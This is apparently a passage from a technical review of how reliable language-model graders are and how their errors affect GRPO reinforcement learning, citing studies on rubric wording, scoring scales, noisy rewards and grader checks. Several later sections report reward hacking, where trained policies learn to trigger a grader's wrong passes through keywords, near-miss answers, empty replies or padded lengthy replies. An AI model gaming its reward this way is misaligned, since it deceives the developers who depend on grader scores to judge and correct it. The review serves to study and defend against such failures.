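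*JudgeSense* (2026) made this kind of comparison and found that rewording changed verdicts more than run-to-run noise did, especially when graders had to give a rating instead of making a choice. The paper also corrects an earlier version of the benchmark, in which one template reversed the meaning of the two possible answers, so graders that read it correctly appeared to contradict themselves. The earlier version also placed the correct candidate first in every comparison, so a grader that always answered "A" would have looked perfect.

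At temperature zero, repeated runs rarely differ, so there is little noise to subtract. But any edit can still reverse a verdict that is almost tied. A sensible baseline is therefore the original prompt with a meaningless change, such as an extra blank line. If a paraphrase reverses no more verdicts than the blank line does, its wording is probably not the cause of the reversals.

Wording and order seem to affect scores less when a rule is short and clear. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), GPT-4o-mini graded with an original rubric, a reworded one and one with the criteria in reverse order. Scores shifted more when the grader worked directly from the rubric text than when the researchers first converted it into a fixed scoring specification and adjusted the scores afterwards. The difference was smaller for simple rubrics with few criteria.

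### Do verdicts change when the rule does?

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether verdicts change when the meaning of a criterion is reversed, using 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench. The researchers had a small model, Mistral-7B, reverse the criterion and kept each conversation and reply the same. They expected every verdict to change, but only 16.8% did for replies from Gemma and 32.2% for replies from LLaMA.

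These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because a reversed criterion doesn't always require the opposite verdict. For example, a reply that never mentions doctors fails both "The reply must recommend seeing a doctor" and its reversal, "The reply must advise against seeing a doctor." The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but the safest test uses an exact negation, such as "The reply must not recommend seeing a doctor", so that every reply passes one version and fails the other. Even so, such low rates suggest that the grader's verdicts often depended too little on the criterion.

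Adding a clause to the rule can settle a borderline case. Suppose the evaluator adds "A count of tablets does not qualify" to record the labellers' decision on the two-tablet reply, and the grader's pass rate on that reply then drops from 70% to 2%. The error rate also drops, and the flip rate falls from 30% to 2%.

The evaluator should also check that the new clause hasn't made the grader too strict. For example, the grader should pass "Take no more than two 20 mg tablets (40 mg) in a day", which mentions a count of tablets but still satisfies the rule. The clause works because it records a decision the labellers made. Han and Kim clarified their rubric without using labels, which may be why the graders agreed more with one another afterwards but not detectably more with experts.

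### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

Evaluators can also keep the rule fixed and edit the reply being graded. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from the research organization RAND that generates such edits automatically. The tool can change only a reply's layout, paraphrase it, lengthen or shorten it, or rewrite it so that the correct verdict reverses. It also has the grader assess unchanged copies, which gives a baseline for the other tests.

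The researchers tried the tool on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain replies to harmful requests, which the graders mostly judged yes or no. PERSUADE contains student essays scored from 1 to 6. The table gives the four graders' average score on each test, where 100% means every verdict was the expected one.

| Test | HarmBench | FORTRESS | PERSUADE |
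|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copies | 68% | 83% | 38% |
| Layout changes (average of three tests) | 56% | 78% | 43% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% | 60% |
| Longer version | 77% | 65% | 43% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | 63% | 50% | – |

Dev, Sloan and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally caused larger drops than paraphrases, with FORTRESS as an exception. The results for unchanged copies weaken this conclusion. On PERSUADE, graders did slightly worse on unchanged copies than on copies with a new layout, so there is no drop to attribute to the layout. Only HarmBench shows the pattern clearly. Most tests used about ten items, too few to settle the question.

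The graders' failure to notice changes that should alter the verdict is more worrying. On FORTRESS, they gave the new correct verdict for only half of the rewritten replies. The researchers also inserted violations into 16 records of AI agents' work. A person then edited 14 of these to make them realistic. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 for this test, missed five violations, and each of the other graders missed two. When the records were edited to comply instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged four of the 16, and each of the other graders wrongly flagged one.

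### What a more detailed prompt adds

In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how several prompt and model settings affected grading on one task. The benchmark has 3,808 requests that an AI agent can answer by calling software tools. Graders scored each agent's plan on its choice of tools, the structure of the inputs, the order of the calls and its coverage of the request. A program supplied the reference scores, and a human annotator agreed with 92.7% of a sample of 480.

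The researchers compared two prompts. One defined each of the four criteria and explained what earned a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. The other briefly named the criteria and asked for a score between 0 and 1. When Qwen3-32B graded plans by Llama 3.3 70B, the detailed prompt brought its scores 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points closer to the reference. When QwQ-32B graded plans by SmolLM3-3B, a much weaker model, the detailed prompt brought its scores 3.9 points closer on easy requests and 2.4 points closer on medium ones, but moved them 0.8 points further away on hard ones.

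Verma, Saha and colleagues attribute the gain to the structure of the prompt, but the detailed prompt also contained more of the rule. Unlike the short prompt, it instructed the grader to ignore input values and accept placeholders, which matches how the program calculated the reference scores. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving the grader the same rule the program used, as the tablet clause does.

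Other settings mattered less. Turning QwQ-32B's reasoning on or off changed its alignment with the reference by at most 0.3 points across 24 comparisons. Varying Qwen3-32B's temperature between 0.3 and 1.0 changed its alignment by at most 0.6 points. These are averages over thousands of plans, so they don't show how many individual verdicts changed.

The default score for doubtful cases mattered more for plans written by weak models. The detailed prompt told graders to give a 1 unless there was a clear violation. The researchers tried a default of 0.5 on hard requests, without showing graders the expected tool calls. Averaged over six graders, alignment rose by only 0.4 to 1.0 points for plans from the three strongest models, but by 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.6 for SmolLM3-3B. Plans from these two models contained more errors that a default of 1 could hide.

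Adding a reference answer to the prompt can also make verdicts worse. Showing the expected tool calls improved the alignment of QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's alignment on medium and hard requests was exactly the same when the prompt showed the expected calls from a different request as when it showed the correct ones. The researchers infer that Gemini relied too heavily on whatever reference it was given.

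### Does the scoring scale matter?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that graders often don't give equivalent scores on different scales. For example, a grader that gives a reply 3 out of 5 may not give it 6 out of 10 or 60 out of 100. Six models and 12 graduate students scored the same 150 items on all three scales. Across all the tasks, the models' scores were closest to the students' on the 0–5 scale and furthest from them on the 0–10 scale.

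Every scale allowed fractions, so the advantage of 0–5 can't come from having fewer possible scores. The best scale also depended on the task, and MT-Bench was one exception to the overall pattern. In a larger test with the models alone, each model's scores on different scales matched well for tasks such as detecting toxic text, but much less well for rating the quality of chatbot replies and summaries. The models ran at temperature 1, so some of the mismatch may be random variation between runs.

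Changing the scoring scale can alter the results even if the criteria stay the same. A pass-or-fail verdict avoids this problem for a rule that a reply either satisfies or breaks. A developer who needs a score should keep the scale fixed.

### Which prompt techniques help?

In an early large search, *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) found few techniques that worked for every grader. They tested 4,480 configurations, combining 80 prompts with seven models, four temperatures and two ways of handling answer order. They ran each configuration on 400 pairs of answers, where the task was to choose the better one, and counted which settings were most common among the top 100 configurations. The form of the verdict mattered almost as much as the model, and a separate score from 0 to 10 for each answer worked best. Requiring JSON, a structured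 data format, made little difference. The models are now old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

**Splitting criteria.** Grading one criterion per call should keep one verdict from influencing another, and it is the default in Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software. Han and Kim cite a 2026 study of essays and instruction-following in which separate calls tended to improve agreement with people. But Dev, Paskov and colleagues found no general advantage in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), where they graded answers to 48 biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required items. The table shows the average error as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

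| Grader | Whole list in one call | One item per call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |

The smaller models did better with one item per call and the larger ones did worse, although most of these differences are within the margin of error. On a second biology task, grading one item per call increased the error for all five graders.

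The same researchers had a model break general rubrics into smaller criteria, which raised GPT-4.1's error on HarmBench from 0.098 to 0.235. Having a model rewrite the whole rubric in more detail raised the error to 0.436. The model could have changed what the experts meant in both cases, so these results are not strong evidence against separating requirements that a rule already lists.

Splitting a rule by hand can change it too. The dose rule could be split into "The reply contains a number with a unit" and "The reply limits the daily amount." The two-tablet reply would pass both, because it contains "20 mg" and limits the user to two tablets a day. But it never states the daily dose in milligrams, so the two criteria together are weaker than the original rule.

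Adding marked examples to the prompt slightly improved accuracy in Autorubric's chemistry test, but the benefit varies between graders. When Rao and Callison-Burch removed three examples from the prompt, accuracy on a set of chatbot conversations fell by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano but rose by 2.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be noise. Salinas and colleagues also found that examples helped large models but hindered small ones.

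**Asking for an explanation.** Salinas and colleagues found that explanations hurt performance, but Biskupski and Kleber found that on pass-or-fail tasks, giving the verdict before the explanation was slightly worse on average, especially for small models. Step-by-step instructions gave the best results for most large models, including GPT-4o, while most small models did better with simpler prompts. Asking a model to review its own first verdict worsened the results of nearly every combination. An explanation can still be worth requesting when a person needs to investigate an error, even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

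**Allowing "cannot tell".** Some graders give a middle verdict even when the prompt doesn't offer one. When Biskupski and Kleber asked whether two statements were "similar" or "not_similar", three models sometimes answered "somewhat_similar". Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric lets the grader answer "cannot assess", and the developer can choose to skip the criterion, give it zero or partial credit, or treat it as a fail. They did not measure whether this option makes the other verdicts more accurate.

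The way the software treats "cannot tell" affects the reward. In the three-criterion example from the first section, the two-tablet reply gets 2/10 = 0.2 when the grader correctly fails it on the dose rule. If the grader answers "cannot tell" and the software skips that criterion, the total weight drops from 10 to 5 and the reward becomes 2/5 = 0.4. The policy would then get a higher reward for being unclear about the dose than for clearly leaving it out. When a rule requires a reply to state something, leaving it out is a violation, so "cannot tell" should count as a fail unless the grader did not receive the whole reply.

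## How do grading errors affect a model trained on them?

When a grader's verdicts are used as rewards, its errors change which replies the model learns to write. Random errors mostly slow training down. It is more dangerous if the model can learn to write replies that the grader wrongly passes, because training can then stop improving the model or make it worse. This can happen even if the grader had a low false-positive rate before training.

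### The average reward under random errors

Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0. The average reward for rule-breaking replies is then the false-positive rate, and the average for compliant replies is one minus the false-negative rate. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, combine the two cases in one formula. Let $r^*$ be the correct reward (1 or 0) and $\tilde r$ the reward that the grader gives. Then

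$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*$$

where $J$ is Youden's J. In the dose example, the false-positive rate is 25% and J is 0.70, so compliant replies earn 0.25 + 0.70 = 0.95 on average and the others earn 0.25. A perfect grader would give 1 and 0. The difference that the policy learns from has therefore shrunk to 0.70 of its proper size. The extra 0.25 does no harm by itself, since adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which replies do better.

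The formula assumes that a grader's errors depend only on whether the reply complies, so every rule-breaking reply has the same 25% chance of passing. Real graders' error rates vary among replies that break the rule. The grader in the running example passes the two-tablet reply in 70% of runs, but would almost never pass "Follow the directions on the pack."

### How GRPO compares replies

Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each reply against other replies to the same prompt. If reply $i$ earns a reward of $r_i$, its advantage is

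$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight equally good replies that all state the maximum daily dose. A perfect grader passes all eight, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training. If the grader instead fails one by chance, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The failed reply gets an advantage of (0 − 0.875)/0.331 = −2.65, and the other seven get (1 − 0.875)/0.331 = +0.38. The algorithm then pushes the policy strongly away from the failed reply, even though it was as good as the others.

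With a false-negative rate of 5%, the grader wrongly fails at least one reply in a group of eight compliant replies 34% of the time. Wrong passes are more common with this grader. If all eight replies break the rule, it passes at least one 90% of the time, and if only one passes, that reply gets an advantage of +2.65.

If the errors are random, each of the eight replies is equally likely to be the one misgraded, so the effects on the model tend to cancel over many groups. They don't cancel if the grader always passes the same kind of rule-breaking reply, because that kind would receive the +2.65 repeatedly.

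The grader's errors narrow the average gap in advantage between compliant and rule-breaking replies in groups that contain both. The table shows the gap for groups of eight, using the error rates from the dose example.

| Share of replies that comply | Gap with a perfect grader | Gap with the dose grader | Signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.33 | 1.36 | 58% |
| 50% | 1.86 | 1.32 | 71% |
| 90% | 2.33 | 1.59 | 68% |

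GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which the grading errors also change, so the signal isn't exactly 70% of its proper size. This grader's errors do the most harm when few replies comply with the rule, which may be the case early in training.

### Do random errors only slow training?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how the share of bad replies changes under GRPO when errors are random. In the simplest version, with one kind of good reply and one kind of bad reply, the share $p$ of bad replies changes at the rate

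$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the training steps and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If J is above zero, bad replies die out. If it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is below zero, bad replies take over. In this model a less accurate grader makes training slower, but the policy ends up in the same place.

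The researchers tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to write Python programs. They checked each answer with unit tests, then flipped verdicts at random. The table shows the share of 594 validation problems the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
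| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matched the sign of J in every row. But training stopped after two passes through the problems, when the noisy runs were still behind the clean one, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught up.

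Some results suggest that random grading errors often cause a lasting loss of accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two smaller Qwen2.5 models on school-level maths problems. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can usually check the answer.) The loss in accuracy from noisy rewards persisted even when the researchers used much more computation to generate extra replies per problem. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, Gupta and Joshi report that random flips of the reward lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Their training runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, the theory in *Rate or Fate?* also predicts a lasting loss, because the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A developer with a fixed budget should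 therefore expect random errors to reduce accuracy somewhat as well as slow training.

### Which kind of error costs more?

In the coding experiment, at a J of 0.3, results were better when all the grading errors were wrong fails (16.0%) than when they were all wrong passes (14.6%). Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives (wrong passes) are especially dangerous.

One possible explanation is the way GRPO normalizes rewards. In one example, the policy solves a problem 13% of the time, and its answers are sampled in groups of eight. If the checker wrongly fails 70% of correct answers and makes no other errors, few answers pass, all of them correct, and the average gap in advantage between correct and incorrect answers is 0.75. If it instead wrongly passes 70% of incorrect answers, most answers pass, and the gap is only 0.60. For a problem that the policy solves 87% of the time, the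 two figures swap. By this reasoning, random wrong passes harm training more while the policy usually fails, and random wrong fails harm it more once the policy usually succeeds.

This might also explain why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found the opposite, with false negatives reducing accuracy faster than false positives. This would fit if its policies solved most of the maths problems. The models and tasks also differed in other ways, so neither result shows which kind of random error is generally worse.

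Even if a developer knows the error rates, correcting each reward like an observed pass rate, by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by J, has no effect under GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the correction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* applies its correction after that step instead. Gupta and Joshi report that it gained up to 6.7 points on maths, using estimated error rates for the reward models. In the work they surveyed, nobody had tested such a correction against wrong passes that the policy can learn to trigger.

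### Flipping whole questions or single replies

Models can sometimes learn well despite many grading errors. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and flipped the rewards for a random share of questions, so that every correct answer to those questions earned 0 and every incorrect one earned 1. With 40% of questions flipped, the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards. At 50%, where the rewards carry no information, training failed.

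Llama 3.1 8B was much less robust, and its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers flipped the rewards for 30% of questions. Flipping a share $q$ of rewards gives a J of $1-2q$, so J was still 0.4, and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value.

The difference probably comes more from what each model learned before this training. Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking any answers. Its accuracy reached 70.2%, then fell as its reasoning grew too long to finish. The rewards seem to have brought out abilities the model already had. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) supports this explanation, because further pretraining on mathematics made Llama respond to reinforcement learning more like Qwen.

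The test may also be unreliable. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems after reading only the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests the Qwen model had seen the problems before. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. A developer teaching a policy a rule it doesn't already follow, such as always stating the maximum daily dose, shouldn't assume that 40% noise would be tolerable.

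The effect of grading errors also depends on which rewards flip together. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems, each with three unit tests. They compared four kinds of random flip, each with a 10% chance. The score is the average share of tests passed, minus a small penalty for badly formatted answers, and it was 0.487 before training.

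| What flips together | Best score |
|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 |
| All verdicts on all replies to a problem | 0.891 |
| One test's verdicts on all replies to a problem | 0.893 |
| All three verdicts on one reply | 0.864 |
| Each verdict separately | 0.854 |

Flips that affected a whole group of replies lowered performance by about 1 point, while flips of separate replies or verdicts lowered it by about 4. The eight equally good replies illustrate a possible reason. If the grader wrongly fails all of them, their rewards are still equal, so every advantage is zero. If it wrongly fails only one, that reply gets an advantage of −2.65. When the replies in a group do differ in quality, reversing every reward reverses every advantage, so with a 10% chance of reversal the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the correct one.

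Lv and colleagues chose to flip whole questions because they expected flips of single replies to have little effect on final performance. The programming results suggest the opposite. The two experiments used different training algorithms, and the algorithm in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* doesn't normalize rewards within a group, which could explain the disagreement. The programming results are also uncertain, because most of the four settings had only two runs and the validation set has only 90 problems. Flipping whole groups 20% of the time lowered performance by less than 1 point on average, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

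An LLM grader that sometimes changes its verdict at random makes the more harmful kind of error, because it grades each reply separately. A grader that misunderstands the question may get the whole group of replies wrong. But it will probably misunderstand that question every time, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips whenever a problem came up again. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about mistakes that a grader keeps repeating.

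### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The policy can't learn to cause random grading errors, because no way of writing makes them more likely. Systematic errors depend on some feature of the reply, and they are exploitable if that feature makes the grader pass a reply it should fail and the policy writes the feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained two models on arithmetic problems, using a program that checked answers correctly except for one deliberate fault. They then tested each model on 500 new problems, with 16 attempts at each.

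| Fault in the checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No fault | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails every right answer in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes every answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes every reply with a harmless keyword | 64.3% | 54.3% |
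| Passes every reply with a keyword tied to a bad habit | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors reduced accuracy by 1 to 14 points. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a particular format did little damage, because the models learned to avoid that format. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual, but later.

Systematic wrong passes did far more harm. When the grader passed near misses, the false-positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. Nearly every reply then earned a reward of 1, so the advantages vanished and improvement stalled. When it passed replies containing the harmless keyword, the policy mostly added the word to otherwise sensible reasoning, and its accuracy also levelled off. The last keyword tended to appear in replies that used an unreliable method. Rewarding the word therefore reinforced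 the method, and the policy lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems.

To predict which faults lead to collapse, the researchers measured whether replies with a given feature $t$ tend to be better or worse than other replies to the same problem:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of replies with the feature, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage reply $i$ would have under a perfect checker. They then trained a separate model for each of 51 short phrases, with a checker that passed any reply containing that phrase. The policy collapsed if the phrase was common before training and $C(t)$ was negative, while its accuracy usually levelled off if $C(t)$ was positive. Phrases that were rare and had a negative $C(t)$ faded away before the policy could exploit them.

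The false-positive rate before training was a poor predictor of how well the model did after training. A checker that passed near misses on only one side of the right answer accepted half the range of wrong answers that a two-sided checker did, so its initial rate was lower. Models trained with it still ended up worse, especially OLMo, perhaps because the one-sided reward pushed their answers consistently too high or too low.

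J can change during training even if the grader doesn't. For the dose rule, suppose the grader passes every reply that gives a number of tablets, and these make up a quarter of the rule-breaking replies. It fails all other rule-breaking replies and wrongly fails 5% of compliant ones. On a fixed test, its false-positive rate is 25% and its false-negative rate is 5%, so J is 0.70. But in training, replies that give a number of tablets receive an average reward of 1.00, compared with 0.95 for compliant replies. If the policy learns to give a number of tablets whenever it breaks the rule, the false-positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to −0.05.

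Language models used as graders can fail in a similar way. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the grader's rewards kept rising. We would expect this pattern if the policy had found an exploitable error, but the researchers did not identify one and did only one training run per grader. Gupta and Joshi describe a clearer case, in which 5 of 10 policies trained on maths against an LLM grader collapsed, mostly into giving replies that contained no answer.

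However, models don't always learn to exploit a repeatable wrong pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on programming problems whose unit tests were too weak to catch some bugs. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but the share of wrong passes didn't grow in any family, even when the researchers doubled the length of training. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. The gaps in the tests differed from problem to problem, so there may have been no single habit a model could learn that would exploit many of them.

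### Is a deterministic grader always the better reward?

Random flips add noise to training, and greedy decoding removes most of them. However, the two-tablet reply may be a case where a deterministic grader does not give a better reward.

At temperature 1, a reply that omits the daily dose passes in 70% of runs, so its average reward is 0.70. A compliant reply occasionally fails by chance and averages 0.95, so training still favors stating the daily dose. If the grader gives its verdict first, both replies get 1.00 under greedy decoding, and training doesn't favor the compliant one.

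Greedy decoding can remove grading errors. If the grader passes a rule-breaking reply in 30% of runs, that reply earns an average reward of 0.30 at temperature 1 and nothing under greedy decoding. In effect, greedy decoding rounds each reply's average reward to 0 or 1, so wrong passes that happen less than half the time disappear and those that happen more than half the time become certain. This may lower the average error rate but still leave the policy with a more reliable error to exploit.

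The closest test is from Egashira and colleagues, who made their systematic errors occur only some of the time. When the checker passed every reply containing the keyword tied to a bad habit, the policy collapsed. When it passed 80% of them, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. Qwen began to collapse, then started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the error and trained almost as well as with a perfect checker. Making the error less frequent also reduced the damage from the near misses and the harmless keyword, which had caused accuracy to level off.

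This supports the idea that an occasional wrong pass is harder to exploit than a certain one, but it doesn't show how a grader's temperature affects training. The checker was a program with an artificial fault, and the researchers didn't test a rate near the two-tablet reply's 70%. Lowering the rate also made the checker more accurate on the affected replies, whereas changing a grader's temperature makes some errors more common and others less common. None of these experiments trained a policy on the same LLM grader at two temperatures, so the case against greedy decoding remains an inference.

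Sampling the grader's verdicts doesn't always stop a model from learning from grading errors. The two-tablet reply still gets a much higher reward than a reply that mentions no dose, so a policy that rarely complies with the rule would learn to write it at any grading temperature. If the grader wrongly passes a reply in every run at temperature 1, the policy can learn to write that reply as easily as it would if the grader used greedy decoding.

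A developer who can run the grader several times on each reply can turn the verdicts into a reward in other ways. The table assumes that the compliant reply passes in 95% of runs, the two-tablet reply passes in 70%, and the runs are independent.

| Reward | Compliant reply | Two-tablet reply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run at temperature 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Average of five runs | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
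| Majority of five runs | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 only if all five runs pass | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Averaging the five runs keeps the gap between the two replies and reduces the noise, while a majority vote narrows the gap. Requiring all five runs to pass separates the replies best, but wrongly fails 23% of replies like the compliant one. This stricter rule may still be worth using if the policy can learn to trigger wrong passes, because random wrong fails usually did less harm in these experiments than exploitable errors. A developer would need to test this on the actual grader and policy.

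## Does a grader that passes a fixed test stay reliable as a reward source?

A grader that passes a fixed test does not always stay reliable as a reward source. The test can screen out graders that make many errors, but it measures error rates on replies written before training, and training changes the replies. In one comparison, two graders whose scores against expert labels differed by only 4 to 6 points led to very different training runs. Developers therefore need to keep checking a grader on the policy's newest replies.

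### Training with a weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, treating the panel's majority vote as the correct verdict. The candidates graded Qwen2.5-7B's replies to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The researchers later trained this same model.

| Grader | Medicine: agreement | Medicine: wrong passes | Science: agreement | Science: wrong passes |
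|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The wrong-pass figures are percentages of all criteria, so they understate the false-positive rates. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B satisfied roughly 29% of the medical criteria. If it violated the other 71%, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed about 15% of those violations and GPT-OSS-120B about 7%.

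The researchers then trained one policy per domain with GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and one with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong grader, keeping all other settings the same. Every 25 training steps they saved a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, and had both the training grader and the panel grade its replies to 300 test prompts. They wanted to know how many of the newly earned passes were wrong. Let $N$ be 1 if the training grader passes a criterion that it failed at the previous checkpoint, let $Q$ be 1 if all three panel members reject that pass, and let $w$ be the criterion's weight. The wrong share of new passes is

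$$\frac{\sum w\,N\,Q}{\sum w\,N}$$

With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The weak grader's reward for the medical policy kept rising until the end of training, but the panel's reward for the same policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Wrong passes increased similarly for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

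The number of wrong passes grew along with their share, and results on an outside test also got worse. This suggests that the share did not rise only because the policy ran out of real improvements, leaving mostly chance flips among the new passes. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations graded by GPT-4.1, the medical policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. Mahmoud and colleagues put this loss at 25% of the earlier gain, although their published scores imply 19%. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

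Training with the weak grader still improved the policy, at least by HealthBench's criteria. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the difference between the graders could be chance.

The panel also consists of language models, so the researchers tested all the graders on about 3,200 expert labels per domain. Panel members had a macro F1 of 79 to 81, GPT-OSS-120B had 80, and GPT-4o-mini had 76 in medicine and 75 in science. GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its supposed errors may be the panel's. The replies in this test came from older GPT-4 models. A developer who saw only these scores might have considered GPT-4o-mini a reasonable way to save money.

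### What the wrong passes had in common

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the wrong passes into three types. The examples below apply them to the dose rule.

| Type of error | Share | Example of a reply that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Take no more than 40 in a day." (no unit) |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The two-tablet reply |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "Take no more than 20 mg at a time." (a single dose) |

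In 32.9% of wrong passes, the criterion required two things and the reply contained only one. In another 21.1%, the grader checked only whether the reply was on the right topic.

GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many wrong passes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both graders and barely changed during training. Language models sorted the errors, so the shares are approximate. Still, a stable mix lets evaluators write test replies of each type before training begins.

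### A better grader can't repair an incomplete rubric

A policy trained only on the dose rule could learn to state the figure and surround it with pages of unnecessary advice. A perfect grader would pass every such reply, because the rule doesn't penalize length.

The medical policy trained with the strong grader developed a similar problem. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy's replies to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's replies on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

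Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by giving much more weight to what a reply includes than to its faults. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. HealthBench's rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to errors and unwanted content, but the policy wasn't trained on them, so we can't tell from them whether a more balanced rubric would have prevented the problem. A stronger grader reduced the drop in overall quality in medicine from 2.26 points to 0.95.

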